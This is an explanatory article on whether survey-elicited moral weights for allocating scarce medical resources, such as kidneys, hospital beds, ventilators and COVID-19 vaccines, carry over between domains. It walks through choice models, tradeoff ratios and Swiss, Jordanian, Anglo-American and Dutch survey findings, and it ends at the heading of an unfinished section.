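# Do moral tradeoffs elicited in one allocation domain predict judgments in another?

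## What is a moral weight, and what would it mean for one to carry over?

A moral weight is a number that measures how strongly some feature of a person, such as age or chance of survival, counts when people judge who should receive a scarce resource. Economists, psychologists and political scientists elicit these weights by asking the public, patients or professionals to choose between, rate or rank possible recipients, and then fitting a statistical model to the answers. Most of this research deals with one resource at a time, such as organs, intensive care beds or pandemic vaccines, as Persad (2017) observed in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*. An allocation domain is a kind of resource together with the setting in which people distribute it. Weights transfer when those elicited in one domain (the source) predict judgments in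 another (the target).

Suppose two people, one 25 and the other 65 but otherwise alike, both need a kidney and only one is available. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, put choices of this kind to 908 British kidney patients and 113 health professionals, and both groups leaned toward the younger candidate. Now suppose the same two people need a COVID-19 vaccine and there is only one dose. Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*, surveyed 15,536 adults and found that a candidate over 65 was about ten percentage points more likely to be chosen than one under 26. The weight on age reversed between the two surveys, but they also differed in country, year, type of respondent and almost everything else they told respondents about the candidates,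 so the resource may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a model fitted to the kidney answers and used to allocate vaccine would have favored the younger person, whom the vaccine respondents tended to pass over.

### From answers to weights

Researchers collect the answers in four main formats. In a rating task, respondents score each option on a scale. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016), Swiss respondents scored allocation rules from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just). In a ranking task, respondents put the options in order. In *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022), they sorted eight groups from soonest to latest vaccination. In a forced choice, respondents must pick one of two or more candidates. In matching, the researcher adjusts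 one quantity until the respondent finds two options equally good. One example is the time trade-off, described in *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, which shortens a healthy life until it seems no better than a longer life in poor health. The format itself can change the answers, which complicates any comparison between surveys.

Most of the weights that researchers might want to carry across domains come from forced choices. The usual instrument is a choice experiment, in which the researcher describes each candidate by a few attributes and varies the levels of those attributes systematically from question to question. Clark and colleagues described kidney candidates by waiting time, tissue match, number of dependents, age and other illnesses, and gave each respondent nine pairs. No single answer reveals a weight. Over thousands of answers, though, it becomes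 possible to work out how much each attribute raised or lowered a candidate's chance of being picked. The standard model for two candidates, the logit model, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(xA − xB)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a respondent picks candidate A rather than candidate B. The lists xA and xB give each candidate's attribute levels, such as age in years and chance of survival in percent, and the list b gives the moral weight of each attribute. The dot means multiplying each difference between the candidates by its weight and adding the products, and exp is the exponential function. The probability is one half when the sum is zero and climbs toward one as the sum grows in A's favor.

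The formula follows from a simple model of choice. Each candidate's value to the respondent is the sum of a part that depends on the listed attributes (b·x) and a random part that the researcher cannot see, and the respondent picks the candidate with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the logit formula. The formula is not specific to medicine or morality. *Public preferences for ecological indicators used in Everglades restoration* sets out the same derivation for choices about a wetland, and *Understanding Health Workers' Job Preferences to Improve Rural Retention in Timor-Leste* applies the two-option version to doctors, nurses and midwives choosing between jobs. The analyst estimates b by finding the weights that make the respondents' actual answers most probable.

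Suppose a hypothetical kidney survey yields a weight of −0.04 for each year of age and +0.06 for each percentage point of survival chance. Candidate A is 35 and has a 70% chance of surviving with the transplant. Candidate B is 60 and has an 80% chance. A is 25 years younger, which contributes (−0.04) × (−25) = 1.0 in A's favor. A's chance of survival is ten points lower, which contributes 0.06 × (−10) = −0.6. The sum is 0.4, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The model predicts that about 60% of respondents would choose A.

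Dividing one weight by another gives a tradeoff ratio. Ten points of survival chance are worth 0.6 on the model's scale and a year of age is worth 0.04, so ten points offset 0.6 / 0.04 = 15 years of age. Had B been 50 instead of 60, the two candidates would have tied. A ratio is much easier to interpret than a raw weight because it is expressed in units that a physician or patient can discuss.

Clark and colleagues expressed their results as ratios against waiting time. They used a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, but the ratios mean the same thing. Kidney patients gave one more dependent the same weight as 1.43 extra years on the waiting list, and being one year younger the same weight as 0.16 years. A 40-year age gap, such as between candidates aged 25 and 65, would offset a little over six years of waiting. Health professionals gave youth three times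 as much weight, 0.48 years of waiting per year of age, so for them the same gap would offset about 19 years.

That last figure is doubtful because the longest wait in the questionnaire was ten years. The same problem is worse for survival. Among patients, the weight on one percentage point of kidney survival was .0624 and the weight on one year of age was .0069, which makes one point worth about nine years of age and ten points worth about ninety. Probably no one believes this. The questionnaire used only survival rates of 86, 89 and 90%, so no respondent judged a ten-point difference, and the answers can't support the model's assumption that the relationship stays linear that far. A tradeoff ratio is safe to use only within the range of levels that respondents saw, and a new domain will often have a different range.

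Forcing a choice can also hide indifference. Clark and colleagues left out a "cannot decide" option because many people in their pilot study felt uncomfortable about choosing and might have ticked it without being indifferent. That worry is reasonable, but some people are indifferent. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public regarding the allocation of donor organs* asked whether a kidney should go to a 30-year-old or a 45-year-old with a similar prognosis, and allowed "no preference" as an answer. 71.5% chose it, and the rest tended to favor the younger candidate. A forced-choice version would probably have produced a modest weight on youth, without showing that most respondents had no preference.

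### The principles behind the weights

Weights describe how people respond to attributes. Ethicists usually argue about allocation principles, which are more general rules for distributing a scarce resource. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) identified eight main principles and grouped them under four core values. Much of the later survey work uses their list.

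| Core value | Principle | Meaning | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Everyone in need has the same random chance | Military draft, school places |
| Treating people equally | First-come, first-served | Whoever arrived or registered earliest goes first | Intensive care beds |
| Favoring the worst-off | Sickest first | Those with the worst prospects if untreated go first | Emergency rooms |
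| Favoring the worst-off | Youngest first | Those who have had the fewest years of life go first | A proposal for pandemic flu vaccine |
| Maximizing total benefits | Save the most lives | As many people as possible survive | Disaster triage |
| Maximizing total benefits | Prognosis or life-years | Those who would gain the most years go first | Early penicillin supplies |
| Promoting and rewarding usefulness | Instrumental value | Those whose future work will help others go first | Workers who produce flu vaccine |
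| Promoting and rewarding usefulness | Reciprocity | Those who have already made sacrifices go first | Past organ donors |

Persad and colleagues argued that no principle is sufficient alone and that any just system has to combine several. Weights set how much each principle counts, and official rules have long used different weights for different resources. At the time of their article, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran organ allocation in the United States, distributed kidneys mainly by waiting time. For hearts, it put heavy weight on how sick the patient was and less on the wait, even though hearts and kidneys often come from the same donor.

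Principles and attributes do not correspond one to one. A preference for the younger kidney candidate may express youngest first, or it may express prognosis, since a younger recipient can expect to live longer. In a pandemic, older people are also in greater danger, so sickest first can favor the candidate whom youngest first would put last. Two surveys may therefore find opposite weights on age among people who hold the same principles, or equal weights that rest on different reasons. Some principles correspond to no attribute. People cannot express support for a lottery by choosing between two candidates, so researchers have to ask about lotteries directly. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) did so in *Lottery or Triage?*, using a scale from 0 to 100 in 14 countries. Average agreement was 37 for a vaccine lottery among nurses and 61 for selection by a committee of physicians.

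### Four strengths of transfer

Whether a weight "carries over" depends on how much has to match. There are at least four standards.

A moral weight keeps the same sign if an attribute that helps a candidate in the source domain also helps in the target domain. Even the sign of the weight on age differed between kidney and vaccine allocation.

Two domains have the *same order of importance* if the attributes that matter most in one also matter most in the other. This order depends on which levels the researcher chose to show. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management* gives the formula for a common measure of importance, which divides the gap in value between an attribute's best and worst levels by the sum of those gaps over all attributes. With the invented weights above, ages from 20 to 70 span 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 and survival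 chances from 50 to 90% span 0.06 × 40 = 2.4, so survival ranks first. If the survey shows only chances from 70 to 90%, survival's span drops to 1.2 and age ranks first, even though respondents' weights are unchanged.

Weights carry over with the *same ratios* if ten points of survival chance offset the same number of years of age in both domains. Ratios are fairer to compare than raw weights, which also reflect how consistently people answer. Suppose respondents in a second survey hold the same values but answer more consistently, so that both invented weights double to −0.08 and +0.12. The ratio stays at 15 years per ten points, but the predicted share for candidate A rises from 60% to 69%.

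The *same choices* standard is met if the formula, with the source domain's weights unchanged, predicts which candidates people prefer in the target domain. This standard matters most in practice, and it can fail when weaker ones are met. Suppose that for a second resource the weight on survival is again +0.06 but the weight on age is only −0.02. The signs are the same as for the first resource, and so is the order of importance if ages range from 20 to 70 and survival chances from 50% to 90%. But ten percentage points of survival now offset 30 years of age. Candidate A's share falls from 60% to just under 48%, so a model built on the first resource would predict the wrong candidate.

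Agreement on choices can also overstate how well moral weights carry over. If a 30-year-old has a 90% chance of survival and a 70-year-old has a 50% chance, anyone who favors younger people and better odds will choose the 30-year-old, however much weight they give each attribute. Only pairs in which the younger person has the lower chance test the ratio between the weights.

All four standards assume that the two domains share attributes. The kidney survey by Clark and colleagues and the vaccine survey by Duch and colleagues each had five or six attributes, and only age plainly appears in both. Tissue match has no meaning for a vaccine, and the risk of passing on an infection, which raised a candidate's chance of vaccination by roughly 15 points, has no counterpart in kidney allocation. A model fitted to kidney choices has no weight for infection risk, so it in effect sets that weight to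 zero.

### Averages and persons

The discussion so far concerns a population's average weights. A separate question is whether a person who cares a great deal about age when allocating kidneys also cares a great deal about it when allocating vaccines. The answer for individuals can be completely different from the answer for the average. The table gives invented weights for four people, where a positive number means priority for the younger candidate and a negative number means priority for the older one.

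| Person | Kidney | Vaccine, case 1 | Vaccine, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Correlation with kidney weights | | 0 | 1 |

In case 1 the averages are identical, so population-level transfer is perfect. But the correlation across persons is zero, so Ana's kidney weight doesn't help predict her vaccine weight. In case 2 the average changes sign, so a health ministry that reused the kidney figure would favor the wrong age group. The four people still stay in the same order, with Dev favoring the young most in both domains and Ana least. Someone who knew the size of the shift (five units here) could predict every vaccine weight exactly from the kidney weights.

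Averages can hide large differences between groups, even within one domain. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, white patients valued a one-point improvement in kidney survival from better tissue matching as much as a year and a half of waiting. For ethnic minority patients, the figure was 0.17 years, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggested that this was because minority donors are scarce and rules that reward close matches put minority patients at a disadvantage. The average for all patients was 1.41 years, close to the figure for white patients, because minority patients made up only about a tenth of the sample.

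A study's design limits which kind of transfer it can reveal. When different people judge each resource (a between-subject design), researchers can compare only averages. Comparing each person's judgments across resources requires a within-subject design, in which the same people judge every resource, and an analysis that makes that comparison. Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders (2021), in *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, asked the same 1,461 people about intensive care beds and vaccines but reported average effects for each, so their results address only transfer at the population level.

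### Why it matters to anyone who reuses the numbers

Survey weights have practical uses. For *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* public health experts agreed on the relevant facts about a country and then took part in a choice experiment. The researchers used the results to build a scoring tool that ranks countries for access to vaccines. *Establishment of a value assessment framework for orphan drugs in China* takes a similar approach to drugs for rare diseases, and computer scientists have put survey weights into algorithms for kidney exchange. A new survey takes time and money. Both may be lacking in the first weeks of an epidemic or after an earthquake, but weights from an earlier shortage of something else will be available.

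Even if moral weights transferred perfectly between domains, that would not show that they are fair. Surveys describe what people believe about fair allocation, and Persad pointed out that these beliefs cannot settle what is fair, because if they could, no society could ever be mistaken about its own moral views. He thought public opinion could still draw attention to positions that need a better argument, and that it affects whether a policy lasts once people have to live under it. An agency that borrows weights for the second reason is predicting how the public will react to rules for the new resource, and that prediction may be wrong.

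How much must carry over depends on how the weights will be used. A guideline that gives younger patients some unspecified degree of priority needs only the sign of the weight on age to carry over. A points system needs the ratios between weights to carry over, because it adds up points for age, urgency and prognosis, and candidates' totals are often close. Software meant to stand in for one person's judgment needs that person's own weights to carry over, and a match between two national averages is no evidence that they do.

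## Do people use the same rules for organs, hospital beds and joint replacements?

A survey that asks the same people about different resources can show whether their rules change with the resource. Krütli and colleagues ran one online in Switzerland from December 2013 to May 2014. The 1,267 people who completed it included lay people, general practitioners, medical students and other health professionals. Most of the general practitioners came from the cantons of Zurich and Lucerne, and most of the lay people belonged to a market research panel in German-speaking Switzerland.

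Respondents read about three shortages: 100 donor kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people during a severe flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people whose lives were not in danger. Each supply was enough for one person in five, so the degree of scarcity can't explain differences between the answers. For each shortage, respondents rated nine principles and picked the one they thought fairest. The researchers randomized the order of the questions and resources, and counted a rating of 5 or higher out of 7 as "fair".

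### Lay people and practitioners

Lay people answered much the same way for all three resources. Each time, they rated sickest first and the waiting list highest, and they clearly favored sickest first when they had to pick one principle. For organs, 83.8% rated sickest first as fair, and 69.5% said the same of the waiting list. A lottery, reciprocity and priority for patients who pay part of the cost always came last.

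General practitioners' fairness ratings differed by resource. For organs, 79.7% rated prognosis as fair, 74.5% sickest first, and 72.6% a combination of youngest first, prognosis and lottery. For hip replacements, 84.0% rated sickest first as fair, 65.6% the combination, and 63.7% prognosis. For hospital beds, they rated prognosis slightly above sickest first, according to a later report for the Swiss health ministry by Krütli, Smieszek and colleagues (2017), *Prioritätenliste und Kontingentberechnung*.

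The principle that practitioners chose as the fairest also varied by resource. They clearly favored the combination for organs, split about evenly between sickest first, prognosis and the combination for beds, and mostly chose sickest first or the combination for hip replacements. For organs, prognosis had the highest rating but was not the principle most practitioners chose, so even within one survey the result depended on whether they were rating principles or choosing one.

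Krütli and colleagues compared the groups with odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. Since 69.5% of lay people rated the waiting list as fair for organs, their odds were 0.695 / 0.305, or about 2.3. The practitioners' odds ratio was 0.44, so their odds were about 0.44 × 2.3, or 1.0, which means about 50% of them rated it as fair. That share is approximate because the model also adjusts for gender, age, religiosity, political orientation and health. The table gives the practitioners' odds ratios relative to lay people, with 95% confidence intervals.

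| Principle rated as fair | Organs | Hospital beds | Hip replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 0.47 (0.31–0.72) | 0.57 (0.38–0.86) | 1.06 (0.67–1.68) |
| Waiting list | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | 0.19 (0.13–0.27) | 0.61 (0.44–0.87) |
| Prognosis | 3.35 (2.26–4.98) | 4.68 (3.16–6.93) | 2.52 (1.77–3.58) |
| Combination | 3.79 (2.62–5.49) | 2.60 (1.83–3.70) | 3.62 (2.52–5.18) |
| Youngest first | 2.90 (2.04–4.13) | 1.71 (1.17–2.49) | 2.24 (1.57–3.19) |

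Lay people's answers barely changed across the three resources, so most of the variation in the odds ratios along each row probably comes from the practitioners. The clearest shift is for the waiting list, where the whole interval for beds lies below those for organs and hips. Practitioners were less favorable than lay people to sickest first for organs and beds, but not for hips. In the other three rows the intervals overlap, and practitioners were more favorable than lay people for all three resources.

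Medical students' odds ratio for sickest first, compared with lay people, also rose from 1.07 for organs to 1.99 for beds and 4.06 for hip replacements. Other health professionals answered more like lay people. Medical training may therefore make people's answers depend more on which resource is being allocated, although the survey can't separate the effect of training from that of whatever leads people to choose medicine.

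### What the ratings leave open

The practitioners' shift, the largest in the table, may come partly from the wording. For organs and hips, the waiting list meant the order in which patients had registered, but for beds it meant the order in which they had fallen ill. A doctor could easily reject the rule for beds because a patient who has had flu the longest may already be recovering.

The meaning of prognosis changed even more. For organs, it favored patients who would survive longest because of the transplant; for beds, those most likely to survive the infection with hospital care; and for hips, those with the longest life expectancy. Life expectancy has little to do with how much a new hip would help, and favoring it is close to youngest first in practice. Practitioners' support for prognosis was 16 percentage points lower for hips than for organs, but they may have been reacting to a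 worse version of the principle.

The lists of principles also differed. Respondents judged whether patients who had caused their own condition should have lower priority for organs and hips, but not for beds. They judged whether people with essential roles, such as hospital staff, should go first only for beds. Of the practitioners, 44.3% rated giving these people priority for beds as fair, but the results don't show how they would have rated it for a hospital worker who needed a kidney.

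A more basic limitation is that respondents could call a principle fair without giving anything up. The two lay percentages for organs add up to 153.3%, so at least 53% of lay people must have rated both sickest first and the waiting list as fair. These principles conflict when the sickest patient joined the list recently. By the same arithmetic, at least 54% of practitioners endorsed both sickest first and prognosis, which conflict when the sickest patient has poor chances. Because the survey didn't measure how much waiting time or survival people would trade for urgency, it can't show whether those tradeoff ratios stay the same across domains, only whether the most popular principles do.

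People's ratings of a rule can also differ from their choices between patients. In the university article *A litmus test of fairness* (Rüegg, 2016), Krütli said that lay people consider age an unfair criterion for organ transplants. Yet the British kidney patients surveyed by Clark and colleagues tended to favor the younger candidate. The two surveys had different respondents, but even one person could, without contradiction, reject "youngest first" as a general rule and still let age decide an otherwise close case.

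The published results don show whether individuals were consistent. Among practitioners, 74.5% rated sickest first as fair for organs and 84.0% rated it as fair for hip replacements. The share who rated it as fair for both could be anywhere from 58.5% to 74.5%, and would be 62.6% if the two answers were unrelated. The percentages are therefore compatible with answers that were strongly related or not related. Krütli and colleagues published the individual answers as a data file, so anyone could calculate the correlations.

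Political outlook had nearly the same effect on two judgments across all three resources, which is some indirect evidence of consistency. Each step to the right on an 11-point political scale multiplied the odds of accepting priority for patients who pay by 1.21 for organs, 1.27 for hospital beds and 1.22 for hip replacements. It multiplied the odds of accepting a lottery by 0.88, 0.87 and 0.91, respectively. However, both principles were unpopular, and a similar effect of politics doesn't mean that each person's overall view was the same for all three resources.

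### A partial repeat in Jordan

Yousef, Alhalaseh and colleagues (2021), in *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, reused the kidney and hospital bed scenarios in Jordan. They replaced the hip scenario with one about a new lung cancer drug that 100 patients needed, with enough money to treat ten. They also dropped the lottery from the combination, which left youngest first and prognosis. Their 754 respondents, including 274 lay people and 166 physicians, ranked the principles from most to least important. The table gives the percentage who put each principle first.

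| Principle ranked first | Lay people: kidneys | Lay people: beds | Lay people: cancer drug | Physicians: kidneys | Physicians: beds | Physicians: cancer drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 55.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 33.1 | 44.5 | 41.2 |
| Combination | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 13.9 | 27.2 |
| Prognosis | 12.0 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| Waiting list | 9.5 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

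The article's table lists 4.2% and 13.9% for beds under "youngest first", but these figures almost certainly belong to the combination. They match the odds ratio of 3.70 given for the combination in the article's text. The combination was also fifth in the bed questionnaire, where the table has "youngest first".

Lay people again favored "sickest first", with between 55% and 58% putting it at the top for every resource. Physicians' answers varied more by resource, with "sickest first" tied with the combination for kidneys but well ahead of it for beds. Lay people's answers also varied somewhat, as their support for the combination fell sharply for beds too.

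Physicians were less likely than lay people to rank "sickest first" highest for all three resources, with odds ratios of 0.46 for kidneys, 0.57 for beds and 0.57 for the cancer drug. The first two are almost identical to the Swiss figures of 0.47 and 0.57, though the close match is partly coincidence, because one survey counted first places and the other counted ratings. For the third resource in the Swiss survey, hip replacements, practitioners and lay people did not differ over "sickest first". Perhaps the two groups disagree about it mainly when lives are at stake, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to settle that.

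The waiting list looks much less popular in Jordan, where fewer than 10% of lay people put it first. This is compatible with the Swiss ratings, because few people will put a principle first if most consider it a good second choice.

The Jordanian survey may overstate how consistent lay people were across resources, because it always listed "sickest first" at the top. Yousef and colleagues acknowledged that this may have led more people to select it, which would raise its support for every resource. The Swiss survey randomized the order. Many Jordanian respondents also dropped out, with 754 answering the kidney question, 614 the bed question and 588 the drug question. The Jordanian survey ran in April and May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a shortage of hospital beds was a real concern.

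### Swiss law differs by resource

Swiss law treats organs and pandemic supplies differently. The *Transplantation Act* (2004) names medical urgency, medical benefit and waiting time as the main criteria for organs. The Swiss medical association, FMH, still listed these criteria in a legal guide it updated in June 2026. The government's ordinance, the *Organzuteilungsverordnung* (2007) of the Schweizerischer Bundesrat, gives kidneys first to patients whose lives are in immediate danger. The more detailed *Organzuteilungsverordnung EDI* (2007) of the Eidgenössisches Departement des Innern, the interior ministry, defines this mainly as no longer being able to have dialysis. This priority fits the lay preference for treating the sickest first, but it applies to few people.

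As of April 2024, the rules for everyone else put patients under 20 ahead of adults if the donor was 60 or younger, and adults first if the donor was older. After further checks on antibodies, age and infection status, the remaining candidates are ranked by points for tissue match, antibodies and waiting time. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors gets 160 × 0.5³ = 20 points, and one whose antibodies rule out 90% gets about 117. No principle in either survey covers these antibody points, which help people who would otherwise rarely receive an offer.

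The rules differ even among organs. Most adults who need a liver but are not in immediate danger receive points based on blood tests that indicate how urgently they need a transplant. Sickness therefore still affects priority for a liver at the stage where the kidney rules use compatibility and waiting time.

Krütli and colleagues reported that a regulation in force since January 2016 made three groups eligible for priority for pandemic vaccines and drugs: health workers, people at high risk of complications, and workers in essential services such as security, transport and food supply. According to their 2017 report, the national influenza plan of December 2016 ranked people with many contacts first, such as health workers and schoolchildren, followed by people at high medical risk, workers who keep public services running, and everyone else. The ranking did not use waiting time. Children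 ranked high because they spread the disease, which is not the reason for the "youngest first" rule.

The plan and the survey differ most on health workers. The plan put them in its top group for vaccine, but fewer than half of the practitioners surveyed thought it fair to favor people with essential roles for a hospital bed. This may be because beds differ from vaccines, or because officials differ from practitioners. All three resources in the survey treat people who are already ill, whereas a vaccine goes mostly to people who are still healthy, so "sickest first" has to become something like "most at risk first". Lay people's consistent answers about kidneys, beds and hips are therefore weak evidence of what they would say about vaccines.

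In their 2017 report, Krütli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic and found that vaccinating the youngest first slowed its spread the most. A ranking close to the official Swiss plan did slightly worse, but they expected the public to accept it more readily. The Swiss opinion data they summarized were the ratings for hospital beds, where every group considered youngest first rather unfair. If they based their expectation on those ratings, they assumed that people's opinions about beds also apply to vaccines.

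## Do weights measured for ventilators hold for vaccines?

In the spring of 2020 hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and by December governments were deciding who should get the first COVID-19 vaccines. In *Race and resource allocation*, Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022) asked 2,580 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom closely matched questions about the two resources.

### Matched questions for two resources

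In December 2020 and January 2021, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 1,262 people only about ventilators and 1,318 only about vaccines. Every question presented two candidates, and respondents could choose either one or toss a coin.

In the first questions, which gave only medical information, 71.9% of respondents gave the ventilator to a patient with a 50% chance of surviving with treatment over one with a 40% chance, and 70.8% gave the vaccine to a person with a 15% risk of severe COVID-19 over one with a 10% risk. Larger gaps produced larger majorities. When the candidates were medically identical, 82.7% chose a coin toss for the ventilator and about 86% chose one for the vaccine.

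The researchers then added a second feature to one of the candidates: belonging to a racial minority, being male or being obese. In one British study, these features raised the rate of death from COVID-19 by 48%, 59% and 40% respectively, so their medical importance is roughly similar. One passage in the article suggests that each respondent saw only one of the three features, but the sample sizes imply that everyone judged all three. The table gives the percentage who chose each option when the two candidates were medically equal.

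| Feature | Ventilator: candidate with the feature | Ventilator: coin toss | Ventilator: other candidate | Vaccine: candidate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial minority | 14.8 | 68.9 | 16.2 | 43.6 |
| Male | 11.9 | 65.4 | 22.7 | 44.2 |
| Obese | 13.5 | 45.4 | 41.1 | 59.2 |

Race made almost no difference to who got the ventilator. For the vaccine, 43.6% of respondents chose the minority candidate, 7.2% chose the white candidate, and 49.2% tossed a coin. Respondents gave women an edge for the ventilator in this question but favored men for the vaccine. When Kappes and colleagues combined all the ventilator questions about sex, they found no clear preference.

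### The weight on obesity changes sign

Obesity shows the largest change between ventilators and vaccines. Three times as many respondents gave the ventilator to the healthy-weight candidate as gave it to the obese one. For the vaccine, 59% chose the obese candidate, and the rest chose the healthy-weight candidate or a coin toss. Kappes and colleagues also scored each respondent on how often they favored the obese candidate across all the questions about obesity, including those in which the candidates' medical risks differed. These scores showed a clear preference for healthy-weight candidates for ventilators and for obese candidates for vaccines.

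Obesity had the strongest effect of the three features for both resources. An analyst who compared only importance scores, which ignore direction, would have ranked obesity first both times and missed that its effect had reversed. Kappes and colleagues suggested that respondents may have wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible in both cases. Even if they are right, a model fitted to the ventilator answers would have ranked obese people last for vaccines.

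The 13.5% in the table is a correction. The article gives 11.9% as the share who chose the obese ventilator patient, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.6% to 15.5%. An interval for a percentage of this size should be nearly symmetrical, and its midpoint is about 13.5%. Subtracting the other two answers, 41.1% and 45.4%, from 100% also gives 13.5%. The article's previous sentence gives 11.9% as the share who chose the male patient, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The correction barely affects the reversal.

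A second inconsistency matters more. According to the article's abstract, 23.7% of respondents gave the vaccine to the minority candidate even when that candidate had the lower risk of severe illness. According to the results section, the share was below 15% for both ventilators and vaccines. For ventilators, 12.4% chose a minority patient whose chance of survival was ten points lower. If 23.7% is right, respondents let race outweigh a medical disadvantage about twice as often for vaccines as for ventilators. If the share was below 15%, they used race mainly as a tie-breaker for vaccines, and the tradeoff between race and medical risk may have differed little between the two resources. The article's conclusion applies the 15% limit only to ventilators, which suggests that the error is in the results section. Kappes and colleagues published their data, so the vaccine figure can be checked.

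The change in the average weight on race came from respondents with low scores on the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire intended to detect covert prejudice. They gave race no weight for ventilators but some weight for vaccines. The 27.3% of respondents who scored above 3 gave it no weight for either resource.

British respondents from ethnic minorities answered differently from white respondents about ventilators but not about vaccines. When the two ventilator patients had equal chances, 24.4% of minority respondents chose the minority patient, compared with 13.0% of white respondents. When the minority patient's chance was ten percentage points lower, 22.1% and 6.9% did. Judging from the percentages, the sample had only 86 minority respondents, so these estimates are rough.

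### Different people and different medical scales

Because nobody judged both resources, the survey can't show how many individuals would have reversed their view of obesity. In the ventilator group 41.1% chose the healthy-weight candidate, and in the vaccine group 59.2% chose the obese one. If the same people had given both sets of answers, the share making both choices could have been anywhere from 0.3% to 41.1%, or about 24% if the answers were unrelated. At the low end, almost nobody would have switched from the healthy-weight candidate to the obese one. The average would have reversed because people who chose a coin toss for the ventilator gave the vaccine to the obese candidate, while those who had penalized obesity stopped short of favoring it. An advantage of the design is that respondents couldn't adjust their vaccine answers to look consistent with their ventilator answers.

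The close match between 71.9% and 70.8% is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because whether the weight carries over depends partly on how the analyst defines the attribute. The percentage describing a ventilator patient was the chance of a good outcome, while the one describing a vaccine candidate was the chance of a bad outcome. Respondents favored the lower-risk person for the ventilator and the higher-risk person for the vaccine, so the weight would change sign if an analyst coded both percentages as the risk of a bad outcome. It would keep the same sign if the analyst coded both as the likely benefit of getting the resource.

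The stakes also differed. If both ventilator patients would die without treatment, choosing the one with a 50% chance of survival over the one with a 40% chance saves one more life in every ten decisions. Choosing the vaccine candidate with a 15% risk of severe illness over the one with a 10% risk prevents at most one more severe case in every twenty, and only if the vaccine always works and the candidates would otherwise catch the virus. Not every severe case is fatal. Respondents reacted about equally strongly to a ten-point gap in survival and a five-point gap in the risk of illness. Since larger gaps produced larger majorities, a ten-point gap in the vaccine case would have produced a larger majority than the ten-point gap in survival did.

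This also rules out comparing tradeoff ratios. Even if someone calculated how many points of survival chance offset obesity for a ventilator, and how many points of illness risk offset it for a vaccine, the two numbers would be in different units.

### A Dutch survey without the reversal

Reeskens and colleagues provide the most useful check, because in October 2020 they asked the same Dutch respondents to choose between two people for an intensive care bed and between two people for a vaccine. The profiles varied in age, weight, occupation and whether the person had gone on holiday to Barcelona against official travel advice. The table gives the effect of each feature on a person's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

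| Comparison | Intensive care | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored travel advice, rather than followed it | −31.5 | −28.5 |
| Unemployed, rather than a nurse | −23.4 | −22.3 |
| Administrative assistant, rather than a nurse | −11.5 | −10.1 |
| Body mass index of 31, rather than 22 | −7.4 | −5.0 |
| Aged 77, rather than 27 | −13.6 | No significant difference |
| Aged 52, rather than 27 | No significant difference | +5.4 |

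The sizes of the weights can be compared here because the people, the profiles and the type of question were the same. The weights in the first four rows hardly differ between ventilators and vaccines. Obesity counted against a candidate for both resources, and the gap between −7.4 and −5.0 is well within sampling error. Only the weight on age clearly depended on the resource.

Obesity also had smaller effects in the Dutch survey than in the American and British survey by Kappes and colleagues. For ventilators, the Dutch effect of −7.4 points corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43 against the obese patient in a forced choice between two otherwise identical people. The American and British respondents split about 64 to 36 against the obese patient, if the coin tosses are divided evenly. For vaccines, the Dutch split was about 55 to 45 against the obese candidate, while the American and British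 split was at least 59 to 41 in favor.

Differences between the questions could explain the disagreement. Kappes and colleagues stated each vaccine candidate's risk of severe illness, which drew attention to medical danger. Reeskens and colleagues told respondents that the two intensive care patients had equal chances of survival but gave no medical information about the vaccine candidates. They also described the heavier person as having an "unhealthy weight" and listed this beside the decision to ignore travel advice, so some respondents may have thought more about blame than risk. Heavier people are at greater risk from COVID-19, and Reeskens and colleagues suspected that negative stereotypes influenced the answers. Respondents who considered themselves unhealthy did not penalize the heavier candidate.

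In a Danish experiment summarized by Munzert and colleagues, respondents gave lower priority for vaccination to people who did not follow a healthy lifestyle, which is closer to the Dutch result. Kappes and colleagues found a large reversal, but the public may not generally favor obese people for vaccines. That preference may appear only when a question presents obesity as a danger to the person.

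### Age, health-care work and income in separate surveys

Most surveys covered either ventilators or vaccines, so comparing more countries means comparing different teams' results. The direction of a weight is sometimes comparable across these surveys.

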